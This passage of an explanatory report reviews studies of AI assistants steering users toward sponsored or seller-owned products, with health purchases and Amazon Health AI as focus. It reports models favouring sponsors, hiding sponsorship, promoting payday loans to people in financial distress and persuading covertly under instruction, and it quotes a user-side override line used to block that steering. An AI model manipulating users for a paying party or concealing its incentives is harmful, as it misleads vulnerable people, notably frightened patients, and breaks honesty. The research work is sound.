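where cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term α captures a general leaning towards the sponsor. A higher β means that the model cares more about how much of the customer's wealth the extra cost would consume, and a higher γ means that it cares more about what the company earns. An extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

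Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table*, a replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), reports that raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

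A mild instruction was enough to make the models favor sponsored products, though the customer's ability to pay limited how strongly they did so. The models therefore did not behave much like salespeople on commission, but a higher commission still matters because it gives the provider more reason to write such an instruction.

The models also suggested flights that customers could not afford. On average, they suggested the more expensive flight 21.4% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when customers could afford neither and buying it would have put them further into debt.

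An instruction to serve only the customer helped with most models, but not all. Even under that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often suggested the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, which is hard to explain. In the replication, a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. A provider that writes "act in the customer's interest" in its system prompt therefore has to test whether the model follows it.

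Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to promote the sponsored flight, but when it did mention that flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. In the Mount Sinai study, its successor, Opus 4.6, was the most likely to mention the ad. A possible explanation, which neither study tested, is where the information came from. Models may treat a system prompt as private to the provider, whereas the user can presumably see an ad in their own question.

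### Payday loans and the replication

The loan test is closer to medical vulnerability than the flight test is. A customer in serious financial trouble asks for advice from an assistant whose system prompt includes an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The instruction applies when promoting them is "necessary for the user's benefit". Such a loan would probably make the customer's position worse, so the models could decline to recommend the lenders without disobeying the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always declined. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next recommended the lenders every time when they answered with little or no reasoning.

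Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models suggested the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. GPT-4o's rate was well below what the original results imply, perhaps because OpenAI had since updated the model.

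All ten open-weight models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer was richer, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them. Asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored flight suggestions.

The payday-loan result was more lopsided than in the original study. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring was crude because it counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against borrowing. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated this error rate at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since a sample of that size with no errors would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. But even at that rate, the models would have promoted a lender in the great majority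 of trials.

The replication also found measurement problems that can change some of the other rates by tens of percentage points, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any exact figure.

### From flights and loans to health

A pharmacy's assistant choosing between two equivalent breast forms, one of them from a sponsor, faces the same conflict as the booking assistant. The loan test also suggests that most models will promote a product when instructed to, even if the user is obviously distressed. A frightened patient, like someone who cannot pay the rent, may not shop around.

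The percentages do not carry over to credence goods. The two flights differed mainly in price, which anyone can compare. A buyer of a credence good has no such easy comparison, so steering would be harder to spot. The model might also steer more often, because it could give a respectable reason for recommending almost any product. On the other hand, developers train models to be cautious about medical advice, which might make them less likely to recommend a risky treatment for a sponsor.

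The loan result is compatible with the Mount Sinai finding that ads did not push models towards clearly inferior drugs, because the two tests differed. The clinical cases offered suitable alternatives and contained no instruction to promote anything, while the loan prompt named only lenders and asked the model to promote them. A supplement seller that puts a promotional instruction in its own assistant's system prompt would create conditions closer to the loan test. The Mount Sinai result gives little assurance about how a model would behave there.

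The models' attention to wealth could also lead to bad health advice. A surgeon with a new cancer diagnosis can afford the expensive scan, but she may be as frightened as any other patient, and her income doesn't justify giving her worse advice. If an insurer pays, the model may recommend expensive options more freely because the patient's budget appears unaffected.

All these figures are for models from spring 2026 or earlier. The Mount Sinai researchers used versions from February, and the newest model in the replication is a Qwen release from April. Later models are not necessarily safer. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, larger models treated users better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The two Qwen models from 2026 in the replication promoted payday lenders in 96% and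 97% of trials.

### Where ad text can reach the model

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to its help page, ads run on systems separate from the chat model, advertisers cannot shape or rank replies, and ChatGPT has no access to the ads by default. None of the experiments contradicts this, because the researchers put the commercial material into the context themselves. If an ad never enters ChatGPT's context, it cannot affect the reply in the way the Mount Sinai researchers measured.

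There is little independent evidence that ads are kept separate from answers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that they know of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT shows ads below the reply, apart from the generated text. This confirms the layout, but an ad shown separately on the screen can still be in the model's context.

Tests on the consumer apps would help. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues for such tests because shoppers do not normally use APIs, the connections programmers use to send questions to a model. The study ran 117 real shopping queries through both the ChatGPT and Gemini apps and their APIs.

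The separation matters especially for Google because its Gemini models shifted most in the Mount Sinai study. Schwartz reported that Google now allows some drug ads in AI Mode. If the model that writes AI Mode's answers can read those ads, the study is directly relevant to those answers.

ChatGPT makes an exception to its default when a user opens the menu on an ad and selects "Ask ChatGPT", which shares the ad with the model so that it can answer questions about it. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence these replies either. But in the Mount Sinai study, the text of an ad alone was enough to change some models' recommendations.

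Suppose a woman asks a general question about compression sleeves and sees an ad for one. She selects "Ask ChatGPT", says she had a mastectomy in March, and asks whether the sleeve would suit her. The ad complied with OpenAI's placement rule because she had not yet mentioned her illness when it appeared. Now the ad and the illness are in the same context, much as in the experiment. If she lets ChatGPT refer to her chat history, it can also draw on this conversation in later chats. Her question is sensible, and a good answer might save her money, but ChatGPT should compare the sleeve with alternatives that were not advertised to her.

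Web pages are probably a larger source of promotional text. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

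The share of links that went to sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Grok had the lowest share, but Grok 4.1 Fast had one of the highest rates of sponsored recommendations in the flight test. A model's resistance to one kind of commercial influence therefore doesn't seem to reliably predict its resistance to another.

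The researchers did not run the same questions with the sellers' pages removed, so a link to a clinic does not prove that the clinic changed the answer. Still, some sellers seem to be trying to influence answers. Of the links to businesses, 17.3% went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. A parent who asks about stem cells for an autistic child could get a recommendation for a therapy she never asked about.

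Shopping agents take in ad text through the tools they use. Many connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When an agent requests products from one of these services, the service's operator can include paid items in the reply, which then enters the model's context. Earlier controlled experiments cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording affect which products agents choose.

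Such ads are still rare. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP endpoints, the addresses where agents reach these services, and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. They observed 226 of those endpoints returning ads. Of 122,656 packages that people can install on their own computers, 52 served ads.

These figures are lower bounds because the researchers could not see content that required a login and did not call every tool. They count services rather than users, so one popular shopping service could expose more people to ads than hundreds of obscure ones.

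When ads appear, the model has few cues for recognising them. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys, but the linked product may still have been chosen on merit.

The ads also varied with the user's intent. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of ads as the number of shared ads divided by the total number of distinct ads across the two sets. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Keeping the topic but changing the purpose, for example from a general query to a buying one, lowered the overlap by 0.40. A patient who moves from asking about lymphoedema sleeves to asking where to buy one may therefore get different paid links, while each tool's disclosure stays the same.

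Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field to every paid item in an MCP reply, giving the advertiser, the reason the item was selected and where its link leads. The app could then show this information to the user regardless of what the model wrote. The proposal relies on operators to declare their own ads, most of which they now leave unlabelled. However, the app could check some declarations against the affiliate codes in the links.

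## How people respond to paid steering, and whether labels help

When a model recommends a sponsor's product, the shopper can ignore the suggestion, ask for alternatives or recognise the sales pitch. The most detailed measurement of how people respond comes from e-book shopping, and the most detailed health evidence comes from a hospital chatbot that was biased, but not by a sponsor.

### Choosing a book from a chatbot with a sponsor

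*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and picked one book to receive after the study.

The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. A reader unaffected by the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and any excess over that is due to steering.

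Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, or a model from DeepSeek or Qwen. The detection score in the last column is explained below.

| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
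| Chat placement | Put them first in the chatbot's carousel, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Also told the model to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Also warned participants and marked the books "Sponsored" | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | Told the model to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat produced a rise of only 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34.4 points. An assistant that only lists a sponsored breast form first is probably much less dangerous to a patient than one that argues for it.

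The choice of model did not appear to protect people in the book experiment either, as Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models in any condition. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, they could have missed a moderate difference. Claude Opus 4.5 often resisted a mild instruction to favour sponsored flights, but the instruction in the book experiment was explicit.

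The models praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, but how they treated the other books better predicted what people chose. They attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points. They also gave many unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare.

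These are associations, because the models picked their tactics to suit each conversation. Still, selective caution would be especially hard to spot in health. If an assistant warns that the cheaper breast form can irritate sensitive skin, the warning may be true, and it sounds like good medical advice. The patient cannot tell that the assistant left the same warning out of its description of the more expensive one.

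### What people noticed and what they regretted

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named products that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Under chat persuasion, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, and 80.1% of the products those participants named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most people didn't notice the pitch. Those who did could usually tell which books it was for.

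The 35.1% in the labelled condition is harder to interpret, because the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

To measure how much participants valued the book they chose, the researchers offered each of them $1 to give it up. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. At $1, between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants in each condition kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. People whom the chatbot had persuaded valued their books about as much as everyone else did.

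The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the sponsored book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell by 3.2 points under chat placement and barely changed under search placement. The drop was as large in the labelled group as in the other persuasion groups, which suggests that people had not already learned from the labels what the researchers later revealed.

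This test of regret is limited because it shows whether a book was worth more than a dollar to someone, but not whether another book would have suited them better. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so steered participants probably still got a decent book, and none of them paid for it.

A patient can lose much more, and with a credence good her satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good.

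### A tilt that reached the consulting room

Patients who take an assistant's advice to a doctor have a safeguard that book buyers lack, because the doctor can catch biased advice. *Directional AI Advice* tested in a field experiment whether this safeguard stops a chatbot's bias. In June 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, gave a link to a free chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with 117 of its physicians. The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits.

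The chatbot was wary of medicines and readily recommended tests, which the researchers attribute to developers' desire to avoid liability. They found the same pattern in six widely used models. The chatbot brought up medication and tests in more than 58% of its replies each, while patients mentioned medication in 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%.

Being offered the chatbot lowered the chance of receiving any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of about 87%. It raised the chance of having a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. However, patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. If an unused link changed nothing, the effect on those who did use it is the overall effect divided by that share:

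4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 points fewer prescriptions

2.7 / 0.171 ≈ 16 points more tests

These larger figures apply to the people who chose to use it, who were more often young, male and employed.

The doctors were only a partial safeguard. The changes occurred mainly among physicians who said they valued what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Patients whose doctors listen well may therefore be more exposed to a biased assistant. Three to six months later, the effect on prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients from the chatbot group were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, a difference that was only marginally significant.

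Users' care changed even though the chatbot's interface prominently reminded them that it did not replace professional advice. Every user saw the reminder, so the experiment could not test whether the effect would have been larger without it.

For every 1,000 visits with a chatbot link, about 27 more included a test. A company that sells scans or blood tests could seek the same increase by paying the assistant's provider to have it mention tests often and without caveats, which would require no false statements.

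Commercial bias could still have quite a different effect. The experiment compared a chatbot with no chatbot, rather than a biased one with a neutral one, so some of the fall in prescriptions may reflect information that any good assistant would give, such as a warning about unnecessary antibiotics. But these patients then saw a physician who could refuse a request. A woman who buys a compression sleeve or a supplement through an assistant may have no such check, so the same bias could affect her more.

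### Why disclosing a conflict can fail

Before chatbots, psychologists had found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire with human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

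Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher values, and suggested even higher ones when the people they advised knew about the conflict. Those people discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Participants chose between two lotteries, and the adviser gained if they picked the worse one. They felt more pressure after disclosure because refusing the advice now implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their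 minds later.

The book experiment shows little sign of either problem. Labels did not make the models push harder, and the models used nearly the same tactics with and without labels. The main exception was that models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. People may also find it easier to turn down a chatbot than a person, since there is nobody to offend.

The "Sponsored" label did not backfire, but it may not have helped much. The rate at which people chose sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a rise of one point to a fall of about 12. The two groups also came from separate experiments about three weeks apart, which adds some uncertainty. Even a 12-point fall would leave the rate far above the 20% expected by chance.

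Such a label poses little risk to a seller. Open persuasion with a label led 55.5% of people to a sponsored book, compared with 40.7% for hidden persuasion without one. A company choosing between these approaches would sell more by disclosing the sponsorship and having the model promote the product openly.

### Labels, trust and influence

Many people do not notice a label. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product mentions into its answers. Among participants with an advertising disclosure on screen, 49% noticed no ads. Few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising. Asking may not reveal it, since the models in the flight experiment often left out the sponsorship.

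Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a 2026 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing that a requested product was an ad also lowered trust, because the AI seemed less neutral. These results give a provider that depends on trust a reason to make its labels easy to miss.

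General disclaimers seem to help even less. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers gave paragraphs of advice an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 and generally found them credible whichever disclaimer they saw.

Warning labels can lower people's trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Other banners warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. These lowered trust, but did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

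The gap between trust and influence is less clear than the title suggests. The stronger warnings lowered trust ratings by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.11. The data are therefore consistent with small effects on both, although willingness to make amends hardly changed. The experiment also tested flattery, which may be harder to discount than a sales pitch because it is about the user.

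A much more detailed warning worked better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave 488 people a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the possible motive behind it.

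On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% smaller shift. Some people may have reported less change because they had just learned that the chatbot was manipulating them, but the difference is large. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the advice than on how ethical or reliable they thought the chatbot was.

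These warnings identified the persuasion itself, whereas a "Sponsored" tag identifies the product. For a patient, the equivalent would be a note beside the skin-irritation warning saying that the assistant had raised this risk only for the unsponsored product.

Outsiders cannot easily build such a tool. The chatbot in the experiment wrote down its tactic and motive before each reply, and the interface displayed them. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, an AI classifier agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance, and the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. A provider could supply this information from its own system, but it has little incentive to do so while it profits from the persuasion.

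### Asking for a table first

Users can also try to block the steering themselves. In the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues added one of four short instructions to the customer's message and left the provider's instruction to favour sponsors in place.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight suggested, average of ten open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
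| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The table request, a single sentence that anyone can type, also worked on the two OpenAI models, cutting the rate from 53% to zero. For GPT-4o, it was far more effective than a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer.

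But the table may not account for most of the drop. The instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone cut the rate to 2.4%. The researchers did not test a request for a table without the rule. With flights, the rule is enough to determine the choice, because the two options had similar schedules and one cost about half as much.

It does not solve the problem for a woman choosing a breast form, because she needs help deciding what counts as acceptable. The assistant would have to judge weight, fit and skin tolerance, and it could slant any of those columns in the table. The model in the flight experiment also received both options in advance, whereas a shopping agent that searches for products decides which ones appear in the table and could leave out the cheaper form.

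She could ask for a table that lists each option's price, maker, any payment to the provider and the source of each claim, and that includes at least one option nobody paid to promote. That would make a biased answer easier to check, though the experiment does not show that it would remove the bias.

A frightened patient might never think to ask for another perspective or for proof. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who saw the manipulation warnings asked for another perspective in 106 of their 1,927 messages, or 5.5%. Even if each request came from a different person, 132 of the 238 participants never made one. Participants asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of messages. They were in an online study, with an explicit warning on the screen. Someone alone with a new diagnosis and no warning seems less likely to ask, although none of these studies measured that.

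Maier and colleagues also do not expect their remedy to work for harmful products. They argue that someone in financial distress cannot readily compare offers, so neither informing users better nor comparison sites would protect a customer whom the assistant steers to a payday loan. They did not try the four instructions in the loan experiment, so this claim is untested.

Comparison tables are persuasive in health as well. A table of five supplements marketed as preventing cancer from returning could make buying one look more sensible, when the best advice might be to buy none of them. A comparison helps only if it includes the option of buying nothing.

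### The case for labels

A label is useful to the people who pay attention to it, even if most people don't. Some patients would rather not take sponsored advice, however good the product, and they can avoid it only if they know who paid. The debriefing in the book experiment changed some people's decisions, so the information mattered to them. The labels also raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%.

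Labels can also prompt people to check sources. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with different disclosures of AI use. A one-line disclosure led readers to check sources more often without lowering their trust, while a detailed one increased checking further but lowered trust. The study was small and did not involve sponsorship, but a short label that prompts a patient to check a second source would do her some good even if she still liked the product.

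Labels may also change where providers put their ads. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare answers that differed only in the position of an ad. Readers preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer, among the assistant's own sentences, but preferred labelled ads after the answer, where they also said they would be most likely to click on them.

Ai and colleagues measured stated preferences rather than purchases, but if real users behave the same way, a labelling rule would give providers a commercial reason to keep ads out of the advice. That separation could protect patients more than the label itself, because the model's arguments influenced book buyers much more than a product's position did.

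A label requirement is easier to enforce than a ban on steering. An investigator can show that a paid recommendation had no label with one saved reply and the contract for that recommendation, but may need hundreds of paired tests to show that money changed what an assistant recommended. Where the law requires disclosure, a missing label can be a violation even if no one was misled.

Finally, patients can still read a label in the chat after their fear has passed. A woman who orders an expensive breast form on the night she comes home from hospital may ignore the word "Sponsored". A week later, she or her husband can go back to the chat, see which suggestion somebody paid for and ask a breast-care nurse about it, though this helps only if the shop still accepts returns.

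## Upselling and referral to the seller's own services

A provider that owns a clinic, pharmacy or shop has a conflict of interest even if no sponsor pays it. Its assistant tells a patient what she needs and then offers to supply it, as dentists and car mechanics do. Long before chatbots, economists worked out how this arrangement leads to unnecessary sales and under what conditions it doesn't.

### Why an adviser who sells recommends too much

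*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how sellers of credence goods can cheat by supplying more than the customer needs, supplying less, or charging for something they never supplied. Economists call the first overtreatment, and an assistant does this when it talks a woman into a more expensive breast form than she needs.

Their analysis also shows that a seller gains nothing by recommending the bigger treatment if the customer can check which one she received and the seller earns the same margin on each. A shop that makes $30 on either breast form, for example, loses nothing by being honest about which is better. But it makes nothing if the customer buys neither, so equal margins do not protect her from buying one when she needs neither.

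Overtreatment is common enough in ordinary healthcare for researchers to measure it with a single test patient. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% of the visits ended with a recommendation for unnecessary work. Dentists with fewer appointments booked recommended it more often. The patient also got more of these recommendations when he seemed poorer, at least when he gave the dentist only standard information. By contrast, models in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues steered richer customers more.

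A small model shows how a commission changes advice. It follows the logic of work by the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, who study advisers that sellers pay. Suppose a premium product suits the user with probability q. Compared with the standard product, and after paying the higher price, she gains G if it suits her and loses L if it doesn't. The adviser gives weight w to her interests and earns an extra commission c on the premium product. It recommends that product when

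w[qG − (1 − q)L] + c > 0,

which rearranges to

q > (wL − c) / (w(G + L)).

Let G and L both be $100 and w be 1. Without a commission the threshold is 0.5, so the adviser recommends the premium product only if it is more likely than not to suit the patient. A $40 commission lowers the threshold to 0.3.

The commission harms users whose q lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A woman at 0.4 loses $20 on average by buying the premium form. The adviser still recommends it, because subtracting her loss from its $40 commission leaves $20. Users above 0.5 would get the same advice without the commission, and the adviser still tells users below 0.3 that the standard product is better for them.

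If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of all users fall in the gap. The share of buyers whom the premium product suits drops from 75% to 65%, so most reviews would still be good. If the product is a credence good, some of the other 35% would never find out that it didn't suit them.

Telling the patient about the commission barely helps her in this example. If she cannot judge q herself, following the biased recommendation still gains her $30 on average, compared with nothing if she ignores it. She would do better to ask someone who earns no commission, but if she has nobody else to ask, she is right to follow the advice.

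The next table varies the example, keeping the commission at $40.

| Situation | Threshold without commission | Threshold with commission |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The adviser cares half as much about the user (w = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The adviser cares twice as much (w = 2) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A wrong choice is dangerous (L = $1,000, w = 1) | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The commission hardly matters in the dangerous case because the possible harm far exceeds the payment. Similarly, in the Mount Sinai study, drug ads shifted models' choices among acceptable drugs but not towards clearly inferior ones. Those models earned no commission, though, so the cause may be different.

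In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani show that commissions can also help wary customers by motivating an adviser to find out which product suits them. But when customers wrongly believe the advice is unbiased, sellers can raise both prices and commissions at their expense. Patients who mistake an assistant's warm tone for independence are in this position.

### Amazon Health AI

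When the provider owns the service, c is its own profit on the visit or the product. Amazon has connected most of the possible sources of that profit to one chat assistant. It owns One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics that it bought for $3.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026). It also runs a pharmacy, a shop and a large advertising business. PPC Land (2026) reports that Amazon launched its Health AI assistant for One Medical members in January 2026 and began opening it to other shoppers on its main site and app on 10 March.

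Amazon says its assistant answers general health questions without seeing anyone's records. If a user consents, it can also read her diagnoses, medications, test results and clinical notes through a national network for sharing patient records. It can consider health products she has bought on Amazon, such as vitamins or a blood pressure monitor. When she needs care, it connects her to a One Medical clinician by message, video or in person, and it can help her renew a prescription.

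A woman who asks Health AI about a swollen arm after a mastectomy could therefore end up with a One Medical appointment, a prescription from Amazon Pharmacy and a compression sleeve from Amazon's shop. She might need all three. Amazon can earn money from each, but it usually earns nothing if the best advice is to raise the arm on a pillow and ring her hospital's breast-care nurse.

Amazon offers Prime members in the US up to five free message consultations for more than 30 common conditions. It calls this an introductory offer and values it at up to $145, since other users pay $29 a visit. The conditions include pink eye and urinary infections, as well as hair loss and ageing skin, for which many people need no treatment. Because the visits are free, Amazon's return has to come later, from prescriptions, paid visits or memberships.

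A One Medical membership costs Prime members $99 a year, and whether recommending it counts as an upsell depends on the user. Without it, someone who needs eight message visits in her first year gets five free and pays $87 for the rest, so the membership saves her money only from the ninth visit. For a patient who wants regular appointments at a clinic, the same recommendation could be good advice.

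Amazon is open about wanting new patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, said Health AI should be available to a wider audience, particularly if it introduces more people to One Medical's care. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can't* (2026) reports that virtual visits nearly tripled in the first quarter from a year earlier, and that most now start through Health AI. Amazon Pharmacy had over 60% more customers in the third quarter than a year before. Free visits and faster delivery could explain much of this growth, so the figures do not show that Health AI recommends too much.

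Amazon has set three limits relevant to this conflict of interest. The first is that patients can fill a prescription at any pharmacy, not just Amazon Pharmacy. How much this helps them depends on which pharmacy the app shows first and whether it compares prices.

Amazon says it does not use protected health information from One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy for its advertising business or to market general merchandise in its store. If it keeps that promise, a woman's mastectomy record will not bring sponsored bras into her search results. But the promise does not cover advice from its Health AI assistant, which is supposed to use her record in its answers. PPC Land notes that health chats and sponsored listings can appear in the same session, "separated by policy, but not by interface".

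The third limit is that Health AI recommends products from Amazon's shop "when you ask for them". This is a good rule because it lets the patient decide whether to bring up products, but it is unclear what counts as asking. "Which sleeve should I buy?" clearly does, but "What helps with a swollen arm?" could be a request for a product or an explanation. The rule also covers only when products appear, not which ones, so a patient who asks for a sleeve still depends on the assistant to choose between a $30 one and a $90 one.

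If Health AI is unsure about a clinical recommendation, it sends the user to a human clinician. That rule is good safety practice for any medical assistant, but here the nearest clinician works for One Medical, so a cautious referral can also bring in revenue. A high referral rate would therefore not be enough to tell whether caution or revenue was the cause. The chatbot in the Sichuan hospital experiment also increased testing, apparently from caution alone.

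Some of the assistant's reported behaviour could lose Amazon a sale. Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that many users' needs can be met without a physician. According to Healthcare Dive, Health AI checks a new supplement against the user's prescriptions, recent tests and conditions, and recommends an in-person visit instead of a virtual one for recurring urinary infections. However, these are the company's own descriptions, and no one appears to have published an independent test of whether Health AI favours Amazon's services.

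Users can now also reach clinicians outside One Medical. Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable*, reports that the booking company Zocdoc has made its doctors available through Health AI and Google's Gemini. Doctors pay Zocdoc a one-off fee when a new patient finds them through the company and books, but nothing when an existing patient books or when someone searches for them by name. The arrangement gives patients more choice but also adds a commission, so Zocdoc earns more when a patient tries a new doctor than when she returns to her old one.

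PYMNTS's *Amazon, CVS and Walmart Compete to Help Patients Pick Their Care* (2026) contrasts Amazon and CVS with Walmart, which helps patients find outside clinicians. According to Athni, Microsoft's Copilot Health links to directories that users can search by location, insurance and language. A company that owns no clinics earns no clinic profits from its recommendations, but it may still take a referral fee.

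### The case for integration

An assistant that belongs to a clinic can quickly move a patient from advice to care. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) cites a 2025 survey that found American patients wait an average of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor. Patients can message Amazon's clinicians at any hour. A woman with a hot, red patch near her surgical scar may have an infection, and an answer tonight from a slightly self-interested clinic is far more useful to her than impartial advice to see a doctor some time next month.

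Integration also helps with continuity. When Health AI refers a patient to One Medical, she can send the clinician a summary of the chat, which arrives with information from her record, such as medications and allergies, so she doesn't have to explain her operation again. She can also decline to share it, which matters because Diamond says some people tell an AI things they would not tell their own doctor.

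A seller's own assistant can also help patients follow through on care. Prakash Bulusu, the chief technology officer of Amazon's health business, said he had forgotten the blood tests due after his annual physical. Health AI mentioned them in his first session, and he booked them. An assistant without access to his records or the clinic's calendar could not have done the same. An executive's story about his own product is weak evidence, but forgotten tests are a real problem.

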